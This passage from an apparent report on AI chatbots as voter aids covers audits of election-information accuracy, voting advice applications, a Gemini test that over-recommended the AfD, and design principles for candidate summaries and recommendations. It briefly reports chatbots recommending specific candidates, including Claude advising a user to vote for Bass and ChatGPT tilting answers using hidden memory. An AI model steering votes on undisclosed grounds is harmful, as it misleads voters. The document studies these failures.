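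*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes a larger audit with less favorable results. In June 2026, the ISD asked six chatbots with web search about voting procedures in ten states. Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 6% were wrong, 6% were out of date, and 16% were basically correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. The average across all six chatbots was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

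ISD found more errors than States United partly because it tested more chatbots and deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, where old information is most likely to mislead. It also counted a missing step as a failure if a voter could lose her vote because of it. Even so, each audit found more omissions than false statements.

In Arizona, States United found that ChatGPT omitted declared candidates for attorney general in 35.7% of answers and for secretary of state in 28.6%. The rate for governor was much higher. In Pennsylvania, ChatGPT and Google's AI search together left out candidates for governor in 44.4% of written answers. Thania Sanchez of States United said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that when a chatbot names only the Republican and the Democrat, "the voter thinks these are the [only] two people running."

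A link to the official list would let users catch such omissions, but the chatbots almost never included one when asked about candidates. ChatGPT's answers about governors instead averaged 5.6 links to Wikipedia. When asked for the nearest polling place, which it couldn't determine without an address, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website 88% of the time. It could evidently direct people to the right office, but it did so mainly when it couldn't answer the question itself.

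A voter guide for a whole ballot also depends on finding the right ballot. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post test of 3,000 AI-written guides for the November election. Given an exact address, chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. By those figures, about 41% of attempts produced the right district. The article calls the 48% an error rate, but a missing district does less harm than a wrong one because the user knows she has to look it up. A wrong district may lead her to study two candidates who aren't on her ballot.

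### How accurate statements can mislead

These audits mostly covered procedures and lists. When an assistant describes candidates' positions, every sentence in its summary can be true and the summary can still point a reader toward the wrong vote.

The choice of issues alone can change how closely each party seems to match a voter. In the earlier example, the voter cared most about immigration and least about taxes, and Party C was her closest match. The table shows how far each party would seem from her if a summary left out one issue. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

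| Issues in the summary | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 26 | 31 | **21** |
| Taxes left out | 24 | 29 | **13** |
| Immigration left out | **6** | 26 | 16 |
| Climate left out | 22 | **7** | 13 |

Leaving out climate moves Party B from the worst match to the best, even though everything the summary says about the party is true. A fact-checker would approve each version. The reader can't easily notice the omission either, because she would already have to know that the parties disagree about climate. An assistant that covers only the issues she mentions leaves the same gap if she forgets one.

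Wording can have a similar effect. If a party promises to abolish a tax and the summary says it favors tax reform, a reader who wants a modest reduction may think the party agrees with her. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections and found that the models tended to soften political language. Designers may encourage this by asking for a neutral tone. Neutral wording should keep the assistant's opinion out of the summary without making an extreme proposal sound moderate.

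Unequal detail, as in Adam Johnson's Senate comparison, is harder to correct because incumbents usually have longer records. Suppose a summary lists eight votes by an incumbent and one statement by the challenger, and a reader agrees with the statement and five of the votes. The incumbent leads five to one if the reader counts agreements, but does worse if the reader counts disagreements, with three to the challenger's none. The imbalance can therefore help either candidate, and assuming that a longer entry is more favorable won't correct it.

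Padding the shorter entry would make things worse. An assistant trying to fill two equal columns can easily guess the candidate's positions from their party, and readers may not be able to tell a guess from a finding. These guesses are often right, but if each has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five guesses in a column will be right only 44% of the time.

Positions guessed from a party label also add nothing to what the user already had. She can see "Democrat" on the ballot and guess that the candidate supports abortion rights. If the assistant makes the same guess and reports it as the candidate's position, she will think research has confirmed her assumption. She is then worse off than with the label alone, because she may no longer feel a need to check whether this Democrat is an exception.

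The *Polistemics* experiment shows when models are likely to guess. Peters and colleagues gave models a passage stating a party's position, asked what the position was, and then altered the passage. Other language models scored the answers on whether they represented the evidence accurately, avoided bias and expressed the right amount of certainty. With a clear passage, the average score was 97%. Adding irrelevant passages lowered it by no more than one point. The score fell to 86% when the researchers removed the evidence, 85% when they made it vague, and 80% when they added a passage that contradicted it. The failures also varied with the party's name, which suggests the models relied partly on prior associations with that party.

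*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asked models to place American parties on issue scales and found that they exaggerated the differences between them more than human respondents did. Careful instructions reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it. Moderate candidates are hurt most when a model guesses their positions from their party.

Users can introduce a wrong guess too, for example by asking why a party opposes something it supports. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested three language models with such questions. The models did not reliably reject the false assumption, even when they had the correct information. ISD's more recent test was more reassuring. The chatbots rejected most false claims about election fraud, and none supported them more than 4% of the time. But news organizations have repeatedly debunked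 those famous claims, and they are unlikely to have done the same for a mistaken belief about a candidate for county assessor.

### When there is little to find

ISD uses the term *data void* for a topic on which authoritative information is sparse. Search engines and chatbots still return whatever exists on such a topic, which for a small race may be the candidate's own website, a neighbor's post and a page that another AI system generated.

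Poor sources matter more in a void because they have little competition. A false page about a school board candidate may be one of only three pages on that candidate, whereas a Senate candidate may have thousands, and newspapers will contradict the false one. Misleading voters is therefore much easier in a small race. ISD's earlier research found that hostile groups influence chatbots by targeting voids. Campaigns already format material for chatbots, and they have a legitimate reason to fill voids too.

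Errors can spread without anyone acting in bad faith. Wilkins reports that the Washington Post traced much of the false information in its AI-written guides to AI-generated websites. One AI system's guess gets published on a web page, and another system cites that page as evidence. If three sites copy the guess, an assistant that counts sources will find three that agree. The assistant should check where each site got its information and count pages that repeat one another as a single source.

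Citations alone don't ensure accuracy. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the sources chatbots cited and how accurate their answers were. GPT-5.5 and Gemini performed similarly although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources.

Restricting an assistant to official documents keeps out unreliable web pages, and for ballot measures this can work well. California's voter guide contains a summary by the attorney general, an impartial analysis, a cost estimate, and arguments and rebuttals from both sides. BallotBot had access to all of this but still replied that the information was not available in 746 of its 6,805 exchanges, or 11%. The guide may not have answered some of those questions, and the search may have missed the answers to others, but users couldn't tell which from the chatbot's standard reply. Candidates for small offices often have no comparable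 official guide, so an assistant restricted to official documents might have only their names and occupations.

### A race for the water board

Suppose two candidates are running for one seat on a local water district's five-member board, and the ballot lists no parties. A voter sends an assistant a photograph of the ballot and asks about the candidates.

Gail Hendricks has served since 2018. The board's minutes show that in March 2025 she voted for a 9% rate increase to replace old pipes, which passed 3–2. Her opponent, Ray Tolliver, has no website. The ballot lists him as a plumbing contractor, and a neighbor has written on Facebook that he is sick of rising water bills. The assistant can find nothing else about him.

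One possible reply fills the gap:

> Gail Hendricks is an experienced incumbent who supports investment in reliable infrastructure. Ray Tolliver is a local businessman who favors fiscal restraint and lower rates. If you value continuity, you may prefer Hendricks, while Tolliver may appeal to voters who want change.

This summary reads well and treats the candidates evenly, but the voter can't tell how little evidence supports it. The description of Hendricks is true but leaves out the rate increase, which is the most useful fact available. Tolliver's supposed views come from his occupation and a neighbor's post, but a plumbing contractor could just as easily favor replacing the pipes and might want to bid for the work. The last sentence frames the race as a choice between continuity and change, although nobody knows what Tolliver would change.

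A better reply says what is missing:

> Gail Hendricks has been on the board since 2018. In March 2025 she voted for a 9% rate increase to replace old pipes. It passed 3–2. I found no statement by Ray Tolliver on rates or pipes. The ballot lists him as a plumbing contractor. A neighbor has posted that Tolliver dislikes rising bills, but I couldn't confirm it. I searched the board's minutes since 2022, the county's candidate filings and the local newspaper. Tolliver's filing lists a phone number.

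Suppose the voter wants someone who will oppose further rate increases, and there is a 60% chance Tolliver would. She may well vote for him after reading either reply, since Hendricks has already voted for one increase. If she does, she has a 60% chance of getting what she wants either way. The second reply is better because it leaves her a reason to look further. If a third of such voters then ask someone who follows the board and is right 90% of the time, the group's average chance rises from 60% to 70%. Others may leave the race blank. Experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest people are less willing to do that once they have an answer from an AI.

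The first reply could also mislead many voters in the same way, because everyone who asks gets the same guess about Tolliver. A few hundred votes based on a wrong guess might decide such a small race.

The second reply isn't perfectly fair. It gives readers a specific reason to oppose Hendricks and no reason to oppose Tolliver, who benefits from having said nothing. Mentioning the old pipes reduces the imbalance because it explains the purpose of the increase. The assistant could also describe what the two dissenting members wanted instead, if the minutes record it. It shouldn't omit the vote to make the entries look equal.

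A lazier assistant could write such a reply by declaring, after one quick search, that little is known. Peters and colleagues rightly count needless doubt as an error alongside false certainty. A voter who reads "no information found" will often stop looking, so an assistant that missed a candidate's website has done real harm. This is why the second reply lists the places searched.

### What a sound summary contains

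A summary for somebody who won't check it has to make its own limits visible. Six requirements follow from the evidence.

- It names every candidate on the official list, gives the date of the list and links to it. If the assistant isn't sure of the user's district, it asks or sends her to the election office before describing anyone.

- It covers the issues the user raised and any others on which the candidates clearly differ and the office has real power. It also tells her briefly how it chose them. For a water board, this means rates, pipes and supply, even if she has only mentioned immigration.

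- For each position, it gives a vote, a decision or a statement, with the date and a link. A short quotation is better than a paraphrase when the strength of a proposal matters. A promise from the candidate's website should appear as a promise, and not as part of her record.

- It keeps inferences separate from findings. "Her party's platform supports this, but I found no statement from her" is useful to a voter who didn't know the party's view. "She supports this" is not an acceptable shorter version.

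- It searches equally hard for each candidate and reports where it found nothing. The entries needn't be the same length. If sources conflict, it describes the conflict instead of averaging them into a moderate position that nobody holds.

- For a ballot measure, it explains what happens after a yes vote and after a no vote, what the measure would cost and who would pay. It then gives the best argument on each side and names the main supporters and opponents. Where experts disagree about the effects, it explains what they disagree about, such as whether rent control would reduce construction.

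For a ballot with 20 races, a summary that met all of these requirements would run to many pages, and few people would read it. An assistant can shorten it by giving only the largest documented difference between the candidates in each race and leaving the rest for follow-up questions. Where it found no difference, one sentence saying so is enough. The user can then research those races herself or skip them.

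## Recommending a party or candidate

After reading a summary, the user still has to work out which candidate suits her. Many people ask the assistant to choose for them. Voting advice applications have ranked parties for European voters since the 1980s, at first on paper, so researchers know a fair amount about how such advice affects people. They know less about whether chatbots give it well.

Chatbots also differ in whether they will recommend a party or candidate. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers asked ChatGPT voting questions through the accounts of 160 users in five states. One question was whom to support for the Senate if the cost of living mattered most. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers, according to preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). But Atkinson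 and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed directly.

### What voting advice applications do to voters

WhoGetsMyVote, a British VAA, works much like the others. It asks users how far they agree with 25 policy proposals, on a five-point scale. Experts have already judged where each party stands on the same proposals. The application adds up the gaps between the user's answers and each party's positions, as the congruence formula does but without weights, and ranks the parties in a bar chart.

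More than half of voters used a voting advice application before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, compared with about a fifth in Germany and around a tenth in Canada. These figures come from survey estimates for 13 democracies that Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues collected in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* Providers' own counts are of uses, and some people use an application more than once. The Dutch StemWijzer's 6.8 million uses before the 2017 election therefore don't mean that 6.8 million of the country's 12.9 million eligible voters used it.

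Early research suggested that voting advice applications (VAAs) had large effects. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz) pooled 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. On average, VAA users' odds of voting were 1.87 times those of nonusers. If 70% of nonusers vote, about 81% of users do. Users' odds of changing their vote or voting intention were 1.44 times as high.

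Most of those studies compared people who had chosen to use a VAA with people who hadn't, and people who seek one out are probably more likely to vote anyway. When Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz looked only at the experiments, the ratios fell to 1.24 for turnout and 1.04 for changes in vote choice, and neither differed clearly from 1. A ratio of 1.24 would mean turnout rising from 70% to 74%, with a margin of error from 68% to 80%, so the experiments don't rule out a useful effect. Only four studies measured knowledge, and the largest found that VAA users knew slightly less about the parties' positions.

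Swiss cantons got a voting advice application called smartvote at different times, which allowed a natural test of its effects. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) compared the cantons and found no effect on turnout. Where smartvote was available, voters split their ballots more often, choosing individual candidates instead of a whole party, and no party clearly gained.

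Germann and colleagues argue that earlier experiments were likely to miss effects on the vote. Those experiments mostly encouraged one group to use a voting advice application (VAA) and left the other alone, but some encouraged people didn't use one and some of the others did. In one German study, 65% of the encouraged group used a VAA, as did 29% of the other group. An effect of 7 percentage points among users would then produce a difference of only about 2.5 points between the groups. Many experiments also measured whether people switched parties, which misses voters whom a VAA persuaded to stay, such as a wavering Green voter who stays with the Greens because a VAA ranked them first.

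Their own experiment, during the 2024 British election, avoided both problems. They required half of 3,350 voters to complete WhoGetsMyVote before they could finish a paid survey, and almost all of them did. The other half answered the same 25 questions without seeing a ranking, so the researchers knew which party would have ranked first for each of them.

Immediately after using the VAA, people rated their top-ranked party 1.2 points closer to them on policy than the comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 10. After the election the difference was still 0.4 points. The effect on votes is more informative, because these ratings partly show that people remembered the tool's result, which is a weak kind of political knowledge. Using the VAA made undecided voters 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote for their top-ranked party, but it made practically no difference to those who had already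 decided. Across all voters the increase was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance, but it rose to 3.0 when the researchers counted tactical voters by the party they really preferred. Turnout didn't change.

A ranking therefore influences few people who have already made up their minds, but a fair number of those who haven't. People who ask an assistant whom to vote for presumably resemble the undecided more, so errors in its recommendations are more likely to affect how they vote.

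### Gemini as a voting adviser

In the German test introduced earlier, Atkinson and Saproza used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a VAA for 6,022 people who had voted in the country's 2025 election. Gemini received each person's positions and weights on taxes, immigration and climate, but nothing about age, education or party loyalty. It had to name one party for each person and write nothing else.

The researchers compared each recommendation with the party the person had voted for. They also compared it with whichever of seven parties was closest to the person according to the congruence formula, which they call the expert model.

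Just over half of the voters would have chosen a party closer to their views if they had followed Gemini, and about 12% would have chosen one further away. For just over a third, Gemini recommended the party they had already chosen. The average gain in congruence was 7.84, equivalent to moving about one and a half points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

Voters who knew less probably stood to gain more. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for those with the least formal education than for those with the most. Less interested and less educated voters had chosen parties further from their own positions, which left more room for improvement. Neither interest nor education was clearly related to how far Gemini's recommendations fell short of the best match.

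Gemini missed the best match for 32% of voters, and its errors were systematic. It recommended the AfD, a far-right party, to 29% of the sample, while the expert model matched 19–20% to the AfD and only 15% had voted for it. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was the center-right CDU/CSU or the pro-market FDP. The expert model matched 5% of voters to Die Linke, on the far left, but Gemini recommended it to under 2% and mostly recommended the center-left SPD to the rest. Gemini rarely recommended the BSW, a small party that is hard to place on the left or right.

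So Gemini usually identified the voter's side of politics correctly but recommended the wrong party. This matters because a conservative who wants somewhat lower immigration may object strongly to voting for the AfD. The errors also leaned toward the AfD, so they wouldn't have canceled out. In this sample alone, Gemini recommended the AfD to between 500 and 600 too many people.

Atkinson and Saproza can't say why this happened but suggest several explanations. The AfD has received extensive news coverage, so Gemini's training data may contain much more about it than about smaller parties. Gemini may place the CDU/CSU nearer the center on immigration than the experts do. Or it may favor parties that take a voter's side strongly, as in the directional rule described earlier. Unequal coverage would explain both the AfD results and the shortage of recommendations for Die Linke. The directional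 rule would explain only the AfD results, because Die Linke also takes strong positions and should have benefited from it.

When the researchers ran the whole test again, 85% of voters got the same recommendation. If the other 15% changed because the model was choosing at random between two parties, about 30% of all recommendations were random, since half of random choices would match by chance. A user who asks once can't tell whether her recommendation was random. The share of recommendations for each party was almost identical in both runs, so asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would make the advice more stable without removing the lean toward the AfD.

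### How far the German result reaches

The most serious limit is that three issues are too few. On any further issue, a voter's distances from two parties can differ by no more than the distance between the parties. If two parties stand three points apart on an issue of the highest importance, which has a weight of 5, including it can change the comparison between them by up to 15.

That is large compared with the gains Gemini produced. The average of 7.84 includes voters who gained nothing or lost, so those who gained must have gained about 15 on average. One additional issue could cancel a gain of that size if the voter cared strongly about it and the two parties were three points apart. The results for Die Linke and BSW voters suggest this may have happened. As the test measured it, they gained the most from Gemini's advice, which was nearly always to vote for another party. Many of them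 may have chosen badly, or they may have chosen based on rents or foreign policy, which the test left out.

The test's inputs were also much tidier than anything a user would type. A user might write that she's fed up with the cost of everything and that immigration has "gone a bit far", and the assistant would have to turn this into positions and weights. The test skipped that step, where an assistant could make many mistakes. It also gave Gemini less chance to correct mistakes, because Gemini couldn't ask a question, name a second party or say that two were tied.

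Gemini answered in batches of 20 voters to save time, so its answer for one voter may have affected its answer for the next. The survey took place after the election, when some people may already have adopted their party's views. If so, their votes would match their views more closely in the survey than on election day, and the test would understate how much advice could have helped. The test also left out nonvoters and covered only one model in one country.

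A designer might also ask why a language model should do the matching at all, since the expert model's formula takes only a few lines of code. An assistant that looked up the experts' placements and ran the calculation would have found the best match for every voter in the test and given the same answer when asked again.

### When different voters get the same answer

The Dutch data protection authority reached a much harsher conclusion when it compared four chatbots with two established VAAs, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, before the country's October 2025 election. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok among the chatbots.

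In more than 56% of cases, chatbots ranked first either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. DutchNews.nl reports that the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, including for voters who should have matched with other parties on the right or left.

These percentages mean little on their own, since they depend on how many of the test cases fit those two parties. A more telling finding in the authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), is that the chatbots almost never put certain parties first, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, even when the user's input matched the party's views exactly. A perfect match has a distance of zero, so no other party can beat it under the congruence formula, whatever the weights. The chatbots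 must have used the wrong positions for these parties or chosen by something other than closeness.

In both the Dutch and German tests, chatbots identified the correct side of politics and then named a prominent party on that side. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had won the most seats at the previous Dutch election. Neither test can prove that prominence caused this pattern. Comparing the tests also can't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because the researchers used different models, voters and parties.

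The authority distinguishes sharply between chatbots and voting advice applications (VAAs), which it says only inform people where parties stand and don't give voting advice. The British experiment makes that distinction look weaker, because undecided voters moved toward whichever party the VAA ranked first. A more important difference from chatbots is that a small party can inspect a VAA's rule and its own listed positions, and complain if they are wrong.

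GermanPartiesQA, the 2025 benchmark by Batzner and colleagues mentioned earlier and cited by Atkinson and Saproza, found that language models did poorly at reproducing German parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers. A chatbot that relies on memory can therefore start with the wrong party positions and recommend the wrong party, even if it understands the voter perfectly and applies a sensible matching rule. In the earlier worked example, moving Party A by one point on immigration was enough to produce a tie.

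Small elections make this worse. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, several websites offered AI-generated voting advice for individual towns. *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), which contains the government's answers to a member of parliament, discusses reports that the tools made many errors and even recommended parties that didn't exist. An official briefing note, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), adds that some tools raised subjects over which a town council has no power. One of the websites, keus.nl, used Claude. The person behind the site took it offline and called it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws.

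The interior minister told parliament that such tools remain unreliable even with very strict instructions. That is plausible if the model must supply the facts from memory, since an instruction to be accurate doesn't give it the list of parties running in Leiden. It is less convincing for tools that take their facts from an official list. The minister also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act treats systems used to influence people's votes as high-risk, which brings stricter rules, though no Dutch authority yet had the power to act against an unreliable voting tool.

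### How to make a recommendation

A better procedure uses the language model for conversation and leaves the facts and arithmetic to something more dependable. It starts with the official list of parties or candidates on the user's ballot, so the assistant can't recommend a party that isn't running or leave small parties out of the comparison.

The assistant then needs the user's positions on the issues. A voter who says she cares most about the cost of living hasn't said what she wants done about it, and every candidate will claim to want lower prices. The assistant has to ask what she would like the government to do, such as cut tariffs, cap rents or leave the market alone.

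The assistant should repeat the voter's answers in words, because numbers are easy to misread. The German survey's tax question runs from lower taxes at 1 to more services at 11, but Atkinson and Saproza's Gemini prompt reverses the scale because they had reversed the item for their analysis. Suppose an assistant accidentally did the same with the voter in the earlier example and read her 4 on taxes as an 8. Party C would still come first, but its lead over Party A would grow from 5 to 17, making the recommendation look safer than it is. If the assistant describes her answer in a sentence, such as "You'd accept somewhat fewer services for lower taxes", she can correct it immediately if it is wrong.

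Asking more questions gives a better match, but people tire of answering. The chatbot that Zhu and colleagues tested went through 10 policy statements before showing a ranked list of parties, and only 39% of its users reached the end, even though the researchers were paying them. An assistant should therefore start with the issues that divide the candidates most, plus any the user has raised, and stop when further answers can't change the result. Because of the limit on how much one issue can count, an issue on which the parties are at most three points apart can move the comparison by no more than 15. If that is the only issue left and the leading party is 20 ahead, the assistant needn't ask about it.

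Zhu and colleagues also let users choose which parties to include. This shortens the conversation, but somebody who picks only the three parties she has heard of won't learn if a fourth fits her better. It is safer to compare all the parties and let her rule some out afterwards.

To learn how much each issue matters to a user, the assistant can ask them to choose between two. For example, it might ask whether they would mind more if a party was wrong on immigration or on climate. This reveals more than asking how important each issue is, because most people call nearly everything important.

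The matching should use positions that have a source and a date, and ordinary code should do the calculation. The assistant can then show the user the vote, program or statement behind each position, and the same answers will always produce the same results. If the assistant can't find a candidate's position, the code can try every possible one to see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the assistant should tell the user that the result depends on a position it couldn't find.

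The user also needs to see the runner-up and how close it came. Percentages are a poor way to show this. In the earlier example, the three parties scored 21, 26 and 31, where lower is better and the worst possible score was 110. As percentages, those scores become 81%, 76% and 72% agreement with the voter, which makes all three parties look like decent matches and hides how easily the first two could swap places.

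Telling her what would change the result is more useful and takes little extra work. For each issue, the code subtracts the leader's distance from the runner-up's. Dividing the leader's overall lead by that difference gives the amount the issue's weight would have to change to erase the lead. The table shows these amounts for the voter in the example, for whom Party C leads Party A by 5.

| Issue | Her weight (1–5) | Distance to A | Distance to C | A minus C | Weight at which A wins |
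|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 4 or more |
| Immigration | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 or less |
| Climate | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | None |

Doubling the weight on taxes would put A first, as lowering the weight on immigration did earlier. Changing only the climate weight would not affect the choice between A and C, so the assistant has no reason to press her about it.

The last step is to name what the comparison left out, which nearly always includes other issues and the candidates' competence. It may also include whether a vote for the best match would be wasted, which matters more in Britain than in the Netherlands. About 14% of participants in the British experiment said they had voted tactically.

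A reply to this voter might then read:

> Based on what you told me, Party C fits you best, with Party A close behind. C is nearer to your view on immigration, and A is nearer on taxes and climate. If taxes matter to you as much as climate does, A fits you better. Party B is well behind unless you care very little about climate. I compared the parties only on these three issues, using their current programs, which are linked below. I didn't consider their leaders' records, housing policy or which parties can win seats.

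The calculation behind these six sentences doesn't include the assistant's own judgment about which issues matter, but it does depend on a choice of rule. Under the directional rule used earlier, the same voter matched Party A. A careful designer would run both rules and treat different results as another sign that Parties C and A are nearly tied.

Recommending a candidate is harder than recommending a party, because candidates' positions are often unavailable. In the water board race described earlier, the assistant had one recorded vote by the incumbent and nothing reliable about her opponent. It could still tell a voter who opposes rate increases that this recorded vote counts against the incumbent. But it would have no basis for recommending the opponent, so it should stop there.

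### Whether the conditions do any work

The sample reply is a conditional recommendation. Some people will prefer an unconditional one, such as "Vote for Party C." They asked for a name, and they came to an assistant because they didn't want to study the parties. A conditional reply leaves them some of that work.

A recommendation that depends on the user's stated positions and weights gives her back the part of the judgment that takes the least effort to check. She won't spend an hour checking where a party stands on pensions, but she can tell in a few seconds whether the assistant has misunderstood her own views, and nobody else can check that as well as she can. If the recommendation is unconditional, she can't see the assumptions she could have corrected. It is also harder to evaluate, because a tester has no stated positions and weights against which to check "Vote for Party C".

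When an assistant knows nothing about the user, an unconditional recommendation can only come from its own ranking of the issues, or from whatever makes it prefer well-known parties. Everyone who asks will tend to get the same name, so a mistake would affect many users in the same way. Some people think an assistant shouldn't name a party or candidate even with conditions attached, and the Dutch authority has asked companies to prevent their chatbots from being used this way. If an assistant does make a recommendation, the evidence favors stating the conditions.

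Saying that a recommendation is based on the user's views does little to guarantee that it is. A chatbot could have begun every answer in the Dutch test with "based on your views" and still recommended the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA more than half the time. A designer can test whether the recommendation depends on the user's views by changing the user's answers and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If a voter switches sides on an issue, calls it her highest priority and gets the same party with a new justification, the views she gave played little part in the choice.

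Assistants may also base their answers on information the user can't see. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and the Algorithms+Elections Project asked every question with this memory on and off. Memory moved the answers slightly toward the user's own party, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Both outright recommendations came with memory on. In one case, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, but gave a balanced answer when memory was off.

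That recommendation may well have suited her, since past conversations can be better evidence of a person's values than one hurried sentence. But if an assistant infers that she is a Democrat and then finds reasons to vote Democratic, it gives her no more guidance than the party label would. If it uses something it remembers, it should include that in the conditions, as in "you told me in March that you support the right to abortion". She can then correct it if, for example, she was asking on behalf of her sister.

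Users may also skip the conditions and look for the party's name. In the British experiment, people afterwards rated both the first-ranked and the second-ranked party as closer to them, by 1.2 and 0.7 points, so they noticed the runner-up. But only the first-ranked party gained in voting intentions, and a narrow lead doesn't justify giving a party that advantage. If a one-point change in any position would reverse the order, as it would for this voter, the assistant might do better to present C and A as level and ask her one more question, about taxes, before recommending either.

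If a user won't answer any questions, an assistant can still say in one line which priority would favor each party and let the user choose. With the three parties in the example, someone who mainly wants better public services would choose C, someone who puts climate policy first would choose A, and someone who mainly wants stricter immigration rules would choose B. This is quick and requires no guess about the user. It works badly for people whose combination of views doesn't match the usual party positions. The voter in the example cares most about immigration and wants stricter rules, so she would pick B, even though its position on climate makes it the worst match of the three.

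## Pointing users to cues they have reason to trust

An assistant can also let users rely on people they already trust to work out which option suits them. It reports who supports and opposes each option, what those people want, and how informative their support usually is, and the user draws the conclusion. For example, a voter who can't judge a transit tax may have a clear opinion of the chamber of commerce, and can use its position on the tax to help her decide.

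Claude partly did this for Mia Taylor, the liberal Democrat in Los Angeles. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups, Claude linked to voter guides and described each race in detail, but also advised her to vote for Karen Bass for mayor.

### Progressives who disagreed

Progressive groups disagreed about the mayoral primary, although Taylor's request was based on the assumption that they would agree. Knock LA, a left-wing local outlet, chose the housing advocate Rae Huang, according to Sway, a site that collects endorsements. The Los Angeles chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, whose members were split between Huang and Nithya Raman, recommended Raman in its voter guide but did not fully endorse her (The Real Deal, 2026). Two progressive council members, Eunisses Hernandez and Hugo Soto-Martínez, backed Bass, according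 to Hoodline (2026), which cites a Los Angeles Times story.

A user who read only one guide would have seen one of these names and not learned that the others had progressive support. An assistant that summarized the guides as "progressives favor Raman" would also have misled her. It should report the split and any difference in how strongly the guides back their candidates, since a recommendation from a divided membership is a weaker signal than an endorsement.

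The cues also changed. After the primary, the DSA-LA co-chair told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that it wasn't yet clear whether the group would endorse Raman in the runoff. LAist's *Democratic socialists endorse Raman in LA mayoral contest* (2026) reports that it later did. The progressive group LA Forward also supported her in its guide for November, *The Los Angeles, California Progressive Voter Guide* (2026). An assistant still quoting the primary guide in October would have understated her support, so assistants should give the date of every endorsement they cite.

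The guides were probably more useful further down the ballot. Knock LA also made picks for at least four Superior Court seats, where the ballot has no party labels and most voters know nothing about the candidates.

Claude's advice on strategy needed a different kind of evidence, about whether Bass or Raman was closer to falling behind Spencer Pratt. Both had to finish ahead of him to keep him out of the top two, so a vote for the one in more danger would help most. Five days after the primary, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Bass had secured a place in the top two and that Raman and Pratt were competing for second. On those figures, a vote for Raman would have done more to stop Pratt than a vote for Bass.

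Claude's advice could still have been reasonable at the time. Earlier polls might have shown Bass as the weaker of the two. Or Taylor might have expected Pratt to reach the runoff however she voted, and wanted him to face the strongest opponent. Bass wasn't obviously the strongest. CBS News' *Nithya Raman ousts incumbent Karen Bass in Los Angeles mayor's race* (2026) reports that Raman beat her in November, though that doesn't show which of them would have done better against Pratt. Taylor needed to know which assumption the advice depended on. An assistant could have given her the latest polls, with their dates, and explained that her vote would help most if she gave it to the candidate closer to losing to Pratt. She could then have chosen for herself in about a minute.

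### What endorsements do for voters who know little

Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny tested endorsements during a real campaign in *Educating the Least Informed* (2009). In two Pennsylvania statehouse races in 2006, they compared voters whom a liberal interest group had been randomly assigned to contact with voters it had not been assigned to contact. The endorsement worked as a cue should, because it helped some Democrats make up for knowing little about politics, while Republicans treated it as a reason to vote against the candidate.

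Boudreau, Elmendorf and MacKenzie (2022), in *The Civic Option?*, tested whether cues help voters choose candidates who share their views. A week before San Francisco's June 2018 special mayoral election, they randomly assigned registered voters to receive the Democratic and Republican parties' endorsements, a table of four candidates' positions on seven local issues, or no information. Everyone then chose between pairs of the candidates, and the researchers used answers to ten policy questions to work out which candidate in each pair was closer to the voter's views.

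Without information, people chose the closer candidate 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. A few party endorsements raised this to 60.0%, almost as much as a table of positions, which raised it to 61.4%. But these endorsements were unusually good cues, because the Democratic Party had endorsed two progressives and the Republican Party a candidate well to the right of the others.

A fourth group could choose what to see. About half wanted information, and three-quarters of those picked the table over the endorsements. People with little interest in politics were more likely than others to ask for something. Among those who asked, information raised the share of choices for the closer candidate by about 9 percentage points. The researchers emailed more than 66,000 people and received 977 completed surveys, so the result may overstate how many voters in general want information. But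 people who ask an assistant a political question have already shown that they want some.

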